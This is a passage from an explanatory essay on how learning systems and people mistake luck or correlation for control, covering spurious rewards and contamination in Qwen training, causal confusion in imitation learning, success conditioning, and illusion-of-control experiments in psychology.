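Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems, which researchers call contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from a test published in May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. These results are hard to explain unless many of the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

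Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the data, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding incorrect answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 by leading it to recall what it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 paper, develops this idea with the hypothesis that such training activates retrieval of stored answers in place of general reasoning.

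The arithmetic test is limited because its long strings of sums and fractions differ from the word problems in MATH-500, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. Contamination and habit can also combine, since a model may have memorised problems along with solutions written in code.

Some of the gain probably reflects a poor starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained models do much worse when the problem is enclosed in chat-formatting markers, and that training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it reached without them. Shao and colleagues found that adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text to each problem raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as high as the coin tosses did. They note that the improvement does not always happen, and most other irrelevant texts may not work as well. Chandak, Goel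 and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose reported starting scores differ from those in official releases or standardised evaluations.

### Gains on problems that no one had seen

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found cases in which rewards assigned by coin toss help on new problems, which contamination alone would not explain. They tested OLMo-2-7B, for which saved versions from many stages of training are public, on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

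At the end of the main stage of its original training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. A slightly later version, from after the developers had begun to train the model on a more selective mixture of texts, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

The eight runs varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and these account for the average gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Drift would produce roughly this pattern, because random updates lead some copies of the model to a useful habit and others to a useless or harmful one.

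Mao and colleagues emphasise the best run in each set, which calls for some caution because identifying that run requires comparing its answers with the correct ones. The rewards gave the model no information about correctness, but a researcher who keeps only the best run introduces that information through the selection. The averages avoid this problem and still show a real gain for some versions.

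Another of their experiments tests whether random rewards help whichever model writes better answers. They collected answers from the earlier and later versions, assigned rewards at random, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
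| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the difference must depend partly on what the model is like before training, not only on how many correct answers happened to win a reward.

Mao and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards on meaningless questions. They replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In its best run, one version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out mathematical habits, which random updates could then strengthen. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may also have just learned to write out its answers more reliably.

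### Which explanation fits which model

Qwen2.5-Math's gains on MATH-500 probably come from both memorised problems and existing habits, including the use of code, that a poor prompt had partly suppressed. The model's word-for-word completions make contamination hard to doubt, and the gains shrink or vanish on newer problems. But contamination doesn't explain why training with random rewards brings out memorised answers, and the evidence that clipping causes this is mixed. Clipping probably makes the model's outputs less varied, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a higher score.

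Contamination can't be the main cause for some of the later versions of OLMo-2, because the problems were new. The best explanation for those is random drift in a model that already has the relevant skills but seldom uses them well. Chen and colleagues also report gains for QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and for a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than they suggest, since they report signs of contamination with MATH-500 in both the original Llama and its teacher. In one run without clipping, this Llama's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its updates grew out of control and the score collapsed.

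There is little improvement to explain in the ordinary Llama models and the finished OLMo-2 models that Shao and colleagues tested. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the overall question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, but the question may have several answers rather than one.

### Crediting the wrong reward

The coin-toss results also show how researchers can acquire a false belief in control. Someone who invents a new reward, trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it, and sees the score rise by 26 points needs to know how much the model would have gained from a reward that carried no information. It is natural to credit the new reward without making that comparison, but this is like counting only how often the light comes on after a press.

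Shao and colleagues report that a published method, which trains a model on a single example with a correct answer, raised scores on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised them by 21.4 points, and correct rewards for the whole training set raised them by 29.1. On those figures, the single example accounts for about 4.6 points of its gain, and the correct rewards account for only 7.7 of theirs. Both the single-example method and another, which rewards agreement among a model's own answers, worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve others.

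Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new rewards on several families of models and compare them with random rewards. This takes a lot of computing, since each of their training runs took about 24 hours on eight specialised processors. The comparison also needs more than one run with random rewards. When results vary as much as those for OLMo-2, a researcher who compared a single run of each kind could easily mistake a lucky run for a better reward.

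## Can imitation teach a machine false causes?

A machine can also learn without any reward, by copying an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program is trained on recordings of what the expert saw and did. Training searches for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is an observation and aᵢ is the expert's action in response. The program then carries out the actions it predicts. It never tries an action during training, so it can easily mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's actions for their cause.

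### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network's input shows only the road. Both predict the driver's braking well. But when the networks drive, the extra information makes the first one worse, because it brakes only if the light is already on, while the second brakes for pedestrians.

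The distinction between "seeing" and "doing" applies here too. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) notes that braking is very likely when one sees the light on, but switching the light on by hand would leave the probability of braking as low as usual.

This error, called causal confusion, differs from a false belief in control. The network is wrong about what causes the expert's action, while someone who presses a dead button is wrong about the effects of their own action. Both errors can last because the data lack the case that would expose them. The network never sees the light on without braking, and the button-presser never goes through a round without pressing.

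De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some imitators the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than the others did, but still scored lower.

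They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that was not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues tried to solve this by searching for the true causes. If n features describe what the imitator sees, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is over a billion for 30 features. They trained one network while hiding features at random, so that it could act on any set. They then either let it act with different sets and recorded the total reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different sets led to the most different actions. Both methods needed evidence that was not in the recordings. Scoring each feature separately let them avoid trying every set. On the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs brought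 performance close to that of imitators that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert also helped on those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

### A stopped car stays stopped

A car's own speed can mislead an imitator in the same way as the light. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to drive in simulated city traffic. In the recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Their cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the "inertia problem". As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict its speed from the camera image, so that it would rely more on visual clues such as a clear road. More recordings may not help, because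 most driving is uneventful and the rare informative moments become a smaller share of the data.

An imitator can also learn to repeat the last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always copies the driver's previous action is wrong only once in the recording, when the driver sets off. If that policy drives the car, the car never moves.

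Wen and colleagues looked for this "copycat problem" in six simulated robots that received their joint positions from two successive frames. They trained another network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts'. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move, and a walking robot fell because it kept one knee straight. Adding the second frame still improved performance in five of the six tasks.

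Their remedy uses an opponent, a network trained to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal features. The imitator learns features that prevent this prediction. The opponent also receives the correct current action, so the imitator is not penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. The method raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The improvement was not significant when the robots worked from camera images.

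### False causes or feedback?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that causal confusion is the wrong diagnosis. An imitator's mistakes change what it sees next, so a small error can take it into situations that the expert rarely met, where it makes more errors. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs "covariate shift". If an imitator makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, its total extra loss can grow as T²ε, but only as Tε if the expert also showed it what to do in the situations it gets itself into. With T = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, these bounds are 100 and 0.1.

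Spencer and colleagues point out that the previous action is not a hidden cause, because the imitator can see it. If the imitator sees everything that influences the expert, and the recordings cover every combination of circumstances, then a flexible enough network with enough data will recover the expert's policy. They therefore attribute the imitator's failures to too little data or too limited a model, and say that feedback makes them worse. With 25 demonstrations per task, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven standard tasks. For example, it scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on a walking task, and 4,605 to the expert's 4,487 on a running task.

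Their argument depends on the recordings covering every combination. Suppose the dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, and the driver alternately brakes for 50 frames and releases the brake for 50. The light then fails to match the driver's action in two of every 100 frames, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops. A network that relies on the light is right 98% of the time, but with enough recordings it can learn from the other 2% that the pedestrian matters. If the light comes on at exactly the same moment as the brake, there are no such frames. "Brake for the light" and "brake for the pedestrian" then predict the recordings equally well, so the equal-likelihood condition holds and the network cannot tell the two rules apart, even with more recordings of the same kind.

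Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would make imitation fail even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with only one decision, so there is no feedback. In familiar conditions, policies biased by a hidden factor score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, a gap that is hard to tell from noise. When the hidden factor changes, the policies follow the wrong rule, and methods that correct for covariate shift cannot fix this. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) applies the causal reading to the disputed examples, treating the hazard that makes the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

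So the right diagnosis and remedy depend on what the imitator can see. If nothing important is hidden, Spencer and colleagues propose running the imitator in a simulator and giving more weight to recordings of the situations it often reaches. This works only if the expert visited those situations at least occasionally.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robot policies now use much larger models and datasets, but misleading cues still cause failures. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm with π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the training recordings, each of two camera positions always appeared with its own instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the arm often did the task previously paired with the camera position instead of the one in the instruction. Adding recordings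 of a third object from both positions eliminated this behaviour. More variety does not always help, though. In a simulation with another model, they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success with new pairings fell to zero.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same substitution in simulation. Their remedy is to train the policy to predict how the task will unfold, in a form that does not change with viewpoint or lighting.

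Similar objects nearby can also mislead a robot. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to put an object in a container in *What Matters, When?*. It succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of simulated trials on two versions of the task, but in only 39.5% and 14.0% when similar objects and containers were nearby. In a test with three distractors of the same colour as the target, it picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick it nearly always completed the task, so it had learned the movements but often applied them to the wrong object.

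*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person takes over when a robot goes wrong, and a small module learns to correct the robot's main model. The right correction is the person's action minus the main model's action. If the module receives the main model's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and must then learn the person's whole action from a few examples. In simulation, the main model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module reduced this to 40.0% if the module received the main model's action and raised it to 95.0% if it did not. Guo and colleagues call the failure causal confusion, although the module may have failed as much because it had too much to learn as because it relied on a false cause.

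| Test | Success with the misleading input | Success after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: camera position, real arm | 20% | 75% |
| Kim and colleagues: camera position, simulation | 0% | 58% |
| Chavan and colleagues: similar objects, real arm, two tasks | 0% and 0% | 65% and 60% |
| Guo and colleagues: main model's action, simulation | 40% | 95% |

Researchers designed these tests to expose the problem, so the results do not show how often robots fail in ordinary use. Chavan and colleagues' real-arm results also come from only 20 trials per task and method. But the problem is not confined to the small networks of 2019. Guo and colleagues call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning under either name, and note that no one has shown that a specialised fix for one version works on another.

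### When a guess becomes evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an imitator can also acquire a false belief about its own actions. The paper's example has a prize in one of two boxes, but two buttons can illustrate the same point. In each round, one button turns on a light and the other does nothing, and either is equally likely to be the one that works. An expert who knows which button works always presses it. The learner has watched the expert many times but does not know which button works in the current round.

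If the learner sees the expert press the left button, it can correctly infer that the left button works:

P(left works | expert presses left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

Now the learner takes the expert's place. Its model of the expert gives each button a probability of ½, so it picks one at random and presses left. If it treats this press as it would treat the expert's, the same calculation raises its belief that the left button works from ½ to 1 before it has seen whether the light comes on. If it had pressed right, it would have become just as certain about the right button. If the left button is dead, the learner is now certain of a control it doesn't have.

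The mistake is to use the expert's probabilities of 1 and 0. The learner had a probability of ½ of pressing left whichever button worked, so the correct calculation is

P(left works | learner presses left) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

This is what it means to treat one's own action as an intervention. The press provides no information about which button works, but the light that does or does not follow it provides plenty. (A person's own choice can be evidence about what someone who thinks alike will do, but this learner does not share the expert's knowledge.)

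When the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the delusion can survive repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a learner treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure then divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so they end up twice as high as before the learner tried the arm.

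When such a learner is almost sure that a wrong arm is best, it still tries the best arm in a tenth of rounds, but its evidence for the wrong arm over the best one grows by about 0.51 nats a round on average. If it treated its choices as interventions, the evidence would instead shift towards the best arm by about 0.38 nats a round. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three deluded learners settled on a wrong arm, and one of them chose it 19 times. All three learners that treated their choices as interventions came to favour the best arm.

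The same thing can happen when a language model reads its own earlier text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after a customer has corrected it. Unlike a sentence from someone who has seen the menu, a sentence the model made up is not evidence about what is on it. The error matters little if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

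Ortega and colleagues propose preventing the delusion by letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. Recordings alone cannot provide this, because once the learner departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the expert would do. More data or a larger network would not remove the bias. The same error can arise when a learner chooses its actions by assuming it will succeed.

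### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already worked out how a learner should act if it has an expert policy for each world it might be in. Their Bayesian control rule gives the probability of each next action as

P(action) = Σₘ P(action | m, history) × P(m),

where m is a possible world and P(m) is the learner's current probability for it. After each round, the learner multiplies P(m) by the probability of the latest observation in world m and rescales the results to add up to 1. It leaves out the probability that the expert for world m would have taken the learner's action, which is the step that caused the delusion. In practice, the learner can follow the rule by Thompson sampling, with the expert for the sampled world choosing the action.

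Ortega and Braun prove that the learner's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under certain conditions. Some of these are necessary because a false belief can satisfy the equal-likelihood condition, as the 50–0 belief about the dead button does whenever the learner presses it. But a learner that gives this belief a probability of 0.9 and follows the rule leaves the button alone in one round in ten, as the expert for a dead button would. In half of those rounds the light comes on, which refutes the belief. If the light stays off, the odds on the belief double from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, and the learner then takes about 19 rounds on average, instead of 10, to leave the button alone again.

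## Does copying only the successes mistake luck for control?

A learner that has no expert to watch can imitate its own successes by making many attempts, keeping those that ended well, and training itself to repeat what it did in them. Russo (2026) calls this "success conditioning" in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Developers often use it on language models. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and further training makes the model more likely to write answers like the rest. The learner never works out how much difference an action makes. It only sees what it did before it succeeded, so one might expect it to credit its actions for results that were due to luck.

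### Asking for a high return

Some tasks have degrees of success. For these, *Decision Transformer* introduced a network of the kind used for language models that learns to act from recordings. *ACT* (2023) explains the procedure. Each step of a recording is labeled with its "return-to-go", the total reward from that step to the end. If an attempt earned 2, 0 and 3, the labels are 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict each action from the label and what has happened so far. To use it, one asks for a high return, say 5, and carries out the action it predicts. If that action earns 2, the request for the next step drops to 3.

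Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong with two gambling machines and a safe option.

| Action | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Risky machine | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Milder machine | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always 1 | 1 |

The recordings contain each action a third of the time. Only the risky machine ever returns 5, so a learner asked for 5 always plays it and loses 5 on average. A request for 1 is more modest, but the milder machine also returns 1 half the time, so it accounts for a third of the recordings with that return. The learner therefore plays it a third of the time and averages

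⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17,

when it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, since these proportions are already exact. When Paster and colleagues trained a real Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps, its best average was −0.02.

Selecting recordings by their return removes the ones in which the machine did not pay, so in those that remain it always pays. Paster and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can reliably get its target result only if knowing that result would not change the odds of what the environment does next. This condition holds when the environment leaves nothing to chance, because repeating the same actions then brings the same return. Most of the standard tests involved little chance, which helped to hide the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2022 proof showed that such methods need a nearly predictable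 environment, among other conditions, to find the best policy.

### Conditioning only on what actions can influence

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups whose labels carry no information about luck, then targets a high average return for a group instead of a high return for a single recording. In the gambling task, ESPER always took the safe option. In Connect Four, against an opponent that would not play in the rightmost column a fifth of the time, it averaged 0.99 out of 1. The Decision Transformer, which sometimes relied on the opponent's lapse, averaged 0.80.

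Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, make the separation explicit. Their method gives each recording a summary z of its future and trains the policy to predict actions from z. It requires that

MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. Under the conditions, z adds no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history, the current state and the action already give. In the gambling task, z may encode which machine the learner played but not whether it paid. A second network learns the average return for each z. To act, the learner samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest average. Here the averages are −5, −2.5 and 1, so it takes the safe option.

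Yang and colleagues prove that a learner using a given z will earn the predicted average if the recordings reflect the real environment and the networks fit them perfectly. The proof does not guarantee the best possible behaviour. For instance, the method can't join the good beginning of one attempt to the good end of another.

Yang and colleagues first tested their method on a bandit whose better arm pays 90% of the time and whose worse arm pays 10%. The recordings contain the better arm in only 10% of rounds. Among the rounds that paid, each arm appears equally often (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a learner that copies only those rounds chooses at random and gets an average reward of 0.5. The method came close to the best possible average, 0.9. In a game of crossing slippery ice, it did no better than a Decision Transformer when the recordings came from a fairly good player, but clearly better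 when they came from a poor one. It also generally did better on simulated robots with random disturbances, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

Robot developers now use a related idea. π\*0.6 (2025) trains a robot's policy on both good and bad attempts, and labels each action according to whether a separate network estimates that it improved the robot's prospects. The estimate is meant to average out luck. But the labels may have little effect on the policy's actions, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found in simple versions of the method.

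### Why copying successes can still help

The bandit with the 90% arm looks like a clear failure of copying, and compared with the best arm it is. But the policy that produced the recordings averaged only

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

so copying its successes nearly tripled the success rate. Russo shows that this is no accident. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) the chance of eventual success after that action, and V(s) the average chance of success in that state. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successes is

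π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Each action appears among the successes in proportion to how often it works. Bad actions sometimes succeed by luck, but copying only the successes still makes actions that succeed more often than average more common and less successful ones rarer.

The dead button shows the same thing. In the table with 500 presses and 500 rounds without one, a learner that keeps only successes sees only the "light on" column, which has 250 rounds with a press and 250 without. Presses make up half the successes and half of all rounds, so the learner goes on pressing half the time and has not mistaken luck for control.

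How much the policy improves depends on what Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s))²,

where the standard deviation is over actions drawn from the original policy. It measures how much the success rate at a state varies with the action drawn there. Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative gain in the success rate if the learner chooses one action by the new policy and then continues as before
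- the size of the change in policy, measured as the sum over actions of (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀
- the action-influence I(s)

The proof uses the fact that the new policy multiplies the probability of each action by Q/V. The average squared difference between that multiplier and 1 is the variance of Q divided by V², which is I. The gain is the average of Q − V with each action weighted by Q/V, which equals the variance of Q divided by V. Dividing by V again gives the relative gain, which is also I. In the bandit, I is 1.78, which matches the relative rise from 0.18 to 0.5.

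If the learner uses the new policy throughout a longer task, the relative gain at each state is at least I. Since I is a square, it can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. With limited data or an imperfect network, the result holds only approximately.

However, the gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the learner starts by choosing each half the time. After one round of success conditioning, it chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to the better arm. The action-influence is 0.0001.

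Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the learner tried at the start. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, so the learner needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

### When "success" is not the goal

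Russo's guarantee and the gambling losses are compatible because they involve different definitions of success. The gambler's goal is a high average return, but the learner copies rounds with a return of exactly 5. To make success reflect the average return, Russo rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling task, −15 becomes 0, −6 becomes 0.45, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1. The three actions then succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.625 and 0.8, and the guarantee applies.

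Any other definition of success is a proxy. For a single decision, Russo shows that

gain from the proxy / gain from the true goal = √(proxy influence / true influence) × correlation,

where the correlation is between how well each action does by the proxy and how well it does by the true goal. A proxy can therefore beat the faithful labels if it separates the actions more sharply, and does harm if the correlation is negative. The gambling task has examples of both.

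| What the learner copies | Influence | Correlation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | – | – | −2.17 |
| Faithfully labelled successes | 0.04 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Rounds that returned 1 | 0.67 | 0.995 | −0.17 |
| Rounds that returned 5 | 2 | −0.81 | −5 |

The request for 1 falls short of the safe option, but it improves on the recordings far more than faithful labelling does. Only the request for 5 makes things worse. Russo found a similar pattern in a simulated bandit with 99 erratic arms that average 0.5 and one steady arm that averages 0.9. Copying only the rounds that scored above a fairly high threshold helped a lot, because the steady arm nearly always passed it. When the threshold was too high, the successes came mostly from lucky draws on erratic arms, and copying them lowered the average reward.

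### What happens to a useless habit

For two actions, pressing with probability p and not pressing, Russo's measure becomes

I = p(1 − p) × (delta P / V)².

Copying successes doesn't change a habit if delta P is zero, or if the learner always does the same thing. Delta P is zero for the dead button, so if success means that the light comes on, copying successes neither strengthens nor weakens the habit of pressing it. A learner that presses 99% of the time keeps doing so and loses 0.1 per press.

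Studying failures as well would not help when a button does nothing, because presses are as common among the failures as among the successes. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) prove in *Learning from Failures* that, for single decisions and with suitable settings, training that also contrasts successes with failures beats copying successes alone, but only where success rates differ between actions.

In practice, a learner copies a limited sample, so its habits also drift by chance, as they do under random rewards. Suppose it starts by pressing half the time, and in each round it copies the proportion of presses among 100 new successes. It will take about 140 rounds on average to reach either always pressing or never pressing, and the two outcomes are equally likely. More rounds can't reverse this, because copying never brings back an action that has disappeared.

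The learner can unlearn the habit if the measure of success includes the penalty for pressing. With Russo's faithful labels, pressing succeeds with probability 5/11 and holding back with probability 6/11, so each round of exact conditioning cuts the odds of pressing by a sixth. A learner that starts out pressing 99% of the time falls below half after 26 rounds, but one that starts at 100% never changes. A stricter proxy that counts only rounds earning the full 1 works faster. Only rounds without a press can earn the full 1, so a learner that copies the rounds that do stops pressing at once, as long as its records contain at least one.

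Thinking for longer than necessary is a wasteful habit of this kind in language models. If success means only a correct answer, a long correct answer counts as much as a short one. Training can make the habit worse. In one coding test in *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made answers much longer but no more accurate.

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured wasted reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Lorup interrupted the model every 2,048 tokens and made it answer. On two sets of problems, 54% and 64% of its reasoning came after these forced answers had settled on its final answer. Lorup then had the model attempt each training problem four times and trained it mainly on the two shortest correct attempts, for two rounds. On 8,983 new problems, the resulting model used 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed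 within one percentage point of the original's. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported a 30% reduction from a similar method without loss of accuracy. The saving depends on how wordy the model is to begin with. For another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Lorup's method saved only about 3% of tokens on the main set of test problems.

The model can't predict whether more thinking will change its answer, so the extra thinking is useless only in hindsight. When Lorup stopped the original model once three forced answers in a row agreed, its accuracy fell by up to 9.2 points. Selecting short attempts also lowered accuracy. When both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the concise one solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, and most of that loss was in competition mathematics, where long reasoning helps.

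## Why do people believe they control outcomes that they do not?

A learner that copies its successes exactly keeps a useless habit at its old strength. When things keep turning out well, people often go further and conclude that they are the reason.

In 1975 Ellen Langer described several experiments on the illusion of control, which she defined as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant" (quoted in Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018, *Behavior and illusions*). She expected it above all in games of chance that resemble games of skill, for instance because the player makes a choice. In the best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, and some picked their own while others took the one the seller handed them. When the seller later asked what price they would accept for their ticket, those who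 had picked wanted almost $9 on average and the others about $2, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

An asking price is only indirect evidence that someone believes they control the outcome. People might ask more for a ticket they chose because they would hate to see it win for somebody else, even if they don't think their choice improved its chances.

### Two buttons and a score

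Ten years earlier, Jenkins and Ward asked people directly how much control they had in a task where the true answer was known. Employees of an American telephone company chose between two buttons 60 times. After each choice, a panel showed either "score" or "no score". The players then rated their control from 0 to 100. Jenkins and Ward had told them that the right answer might be zero, and that control meant being able to produce either result at will. Spectators, who saw the same events on a second display, also rated the player's control.

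| Chance of a score with each button | Delta P | Average rating, players | Average rating, spectators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% / 13% | 0 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| 80% / 50% | 0.3 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 56.9 | 58.0 |

The players gave their highest rating to a problem in which their choice made no difference, ahead of one in which the better button scored four times as often as the other. Ratings rose with the number of successes (a correlation of 0.70). After adjusting for successes, Jenkins and Ward found no significant link between the ratings and the contingency the players had actually seen.

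In another version, players announced before each choice whether they were trying to produce a circle or a square. When one shape appeared 87% of the time, they began to announce it more often. They got the shape they had announced in an average of 39 of 60 trials, and rated their control at 52. They had partly learned to predict the outcome and mistook this for control.

Some people who gave high ratings of control, such as 67, may have meant only that they had got what they wanted. Jenkins and Ward asked 32 students to estimate how often they could produce an outcome in another 60 trials. Half of them also estimated how often it would appear if they tried to produce the other outcome, and the other half estimated how often it would appear if a coin toss decided each choice. The difference between a student's two estimates is a kind of personal delta P, and it had no significant relation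 to the student's rating of control. High ratings are therefore weaker evidence of a false belief in control than they seem, although the differences were no more accurate than the ratings. The presses were also free, so the results don't show how much people would have paid to go on pressing.

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, then see whether a green light came on. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control over the light when it came on often or when they wanted it to. When the outcome was unwelcome, they underestimated the control they had. Most later experiments use some version of this task.

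### Frequent outcomes and frequent actions

When an action has no influence on an outcome, people reliably rate its influence higher if the outcome happens often. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect. Ratings also reliably rise if the action, or any other supposed cause, happens often.

Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, compared the effects of frequent treatment and frequent recovery. They showed 85 people records of fictional patients in sets of 40 and asked them to rate a useless drug from 0 to 100. In some sets, half the patients took the drug and either 20% or 80% recovered. In others, half recovered and either 20% or 80% took the drug. Ratings averaged 25 in the 20% sets and 44 in the 80% sets, and frequent recovery raised them more than frequent treatment did. In two further experiments, the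 order in which people learned about treatment and recovery made little difference.

When people choose how often to act, they often act frequently, which misleads them about their control. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* (Orgaz, Estévez and Matute, 2013), 100 people chose whether to give a drug to each of 100 fictional patients, 80% of whom recovered with or without it. On average, people gave the drug to about 60% of patients, and those who gave it more often thought it more effective (a correlation of 0.42). This could be because people who trust a drug use it more. But Shankar and colleagues set the frequency of treatment themselves, so their result shows that frequency also affects belief.

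Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019), in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world*, argue that using a treatment strengthens people's belief that it works, which leads them to use it more. They describe an experiment with two fictional drugs, only one of which had a side effect. People gave the drug without the side effect more often, and those who gave a drug often were more likely to think it worked. Side effects can therefore protect people from a false belief by making them use a treatment less. Harmless remedies for ailments that clear up by themselves, such as colds, don't offer this protection.

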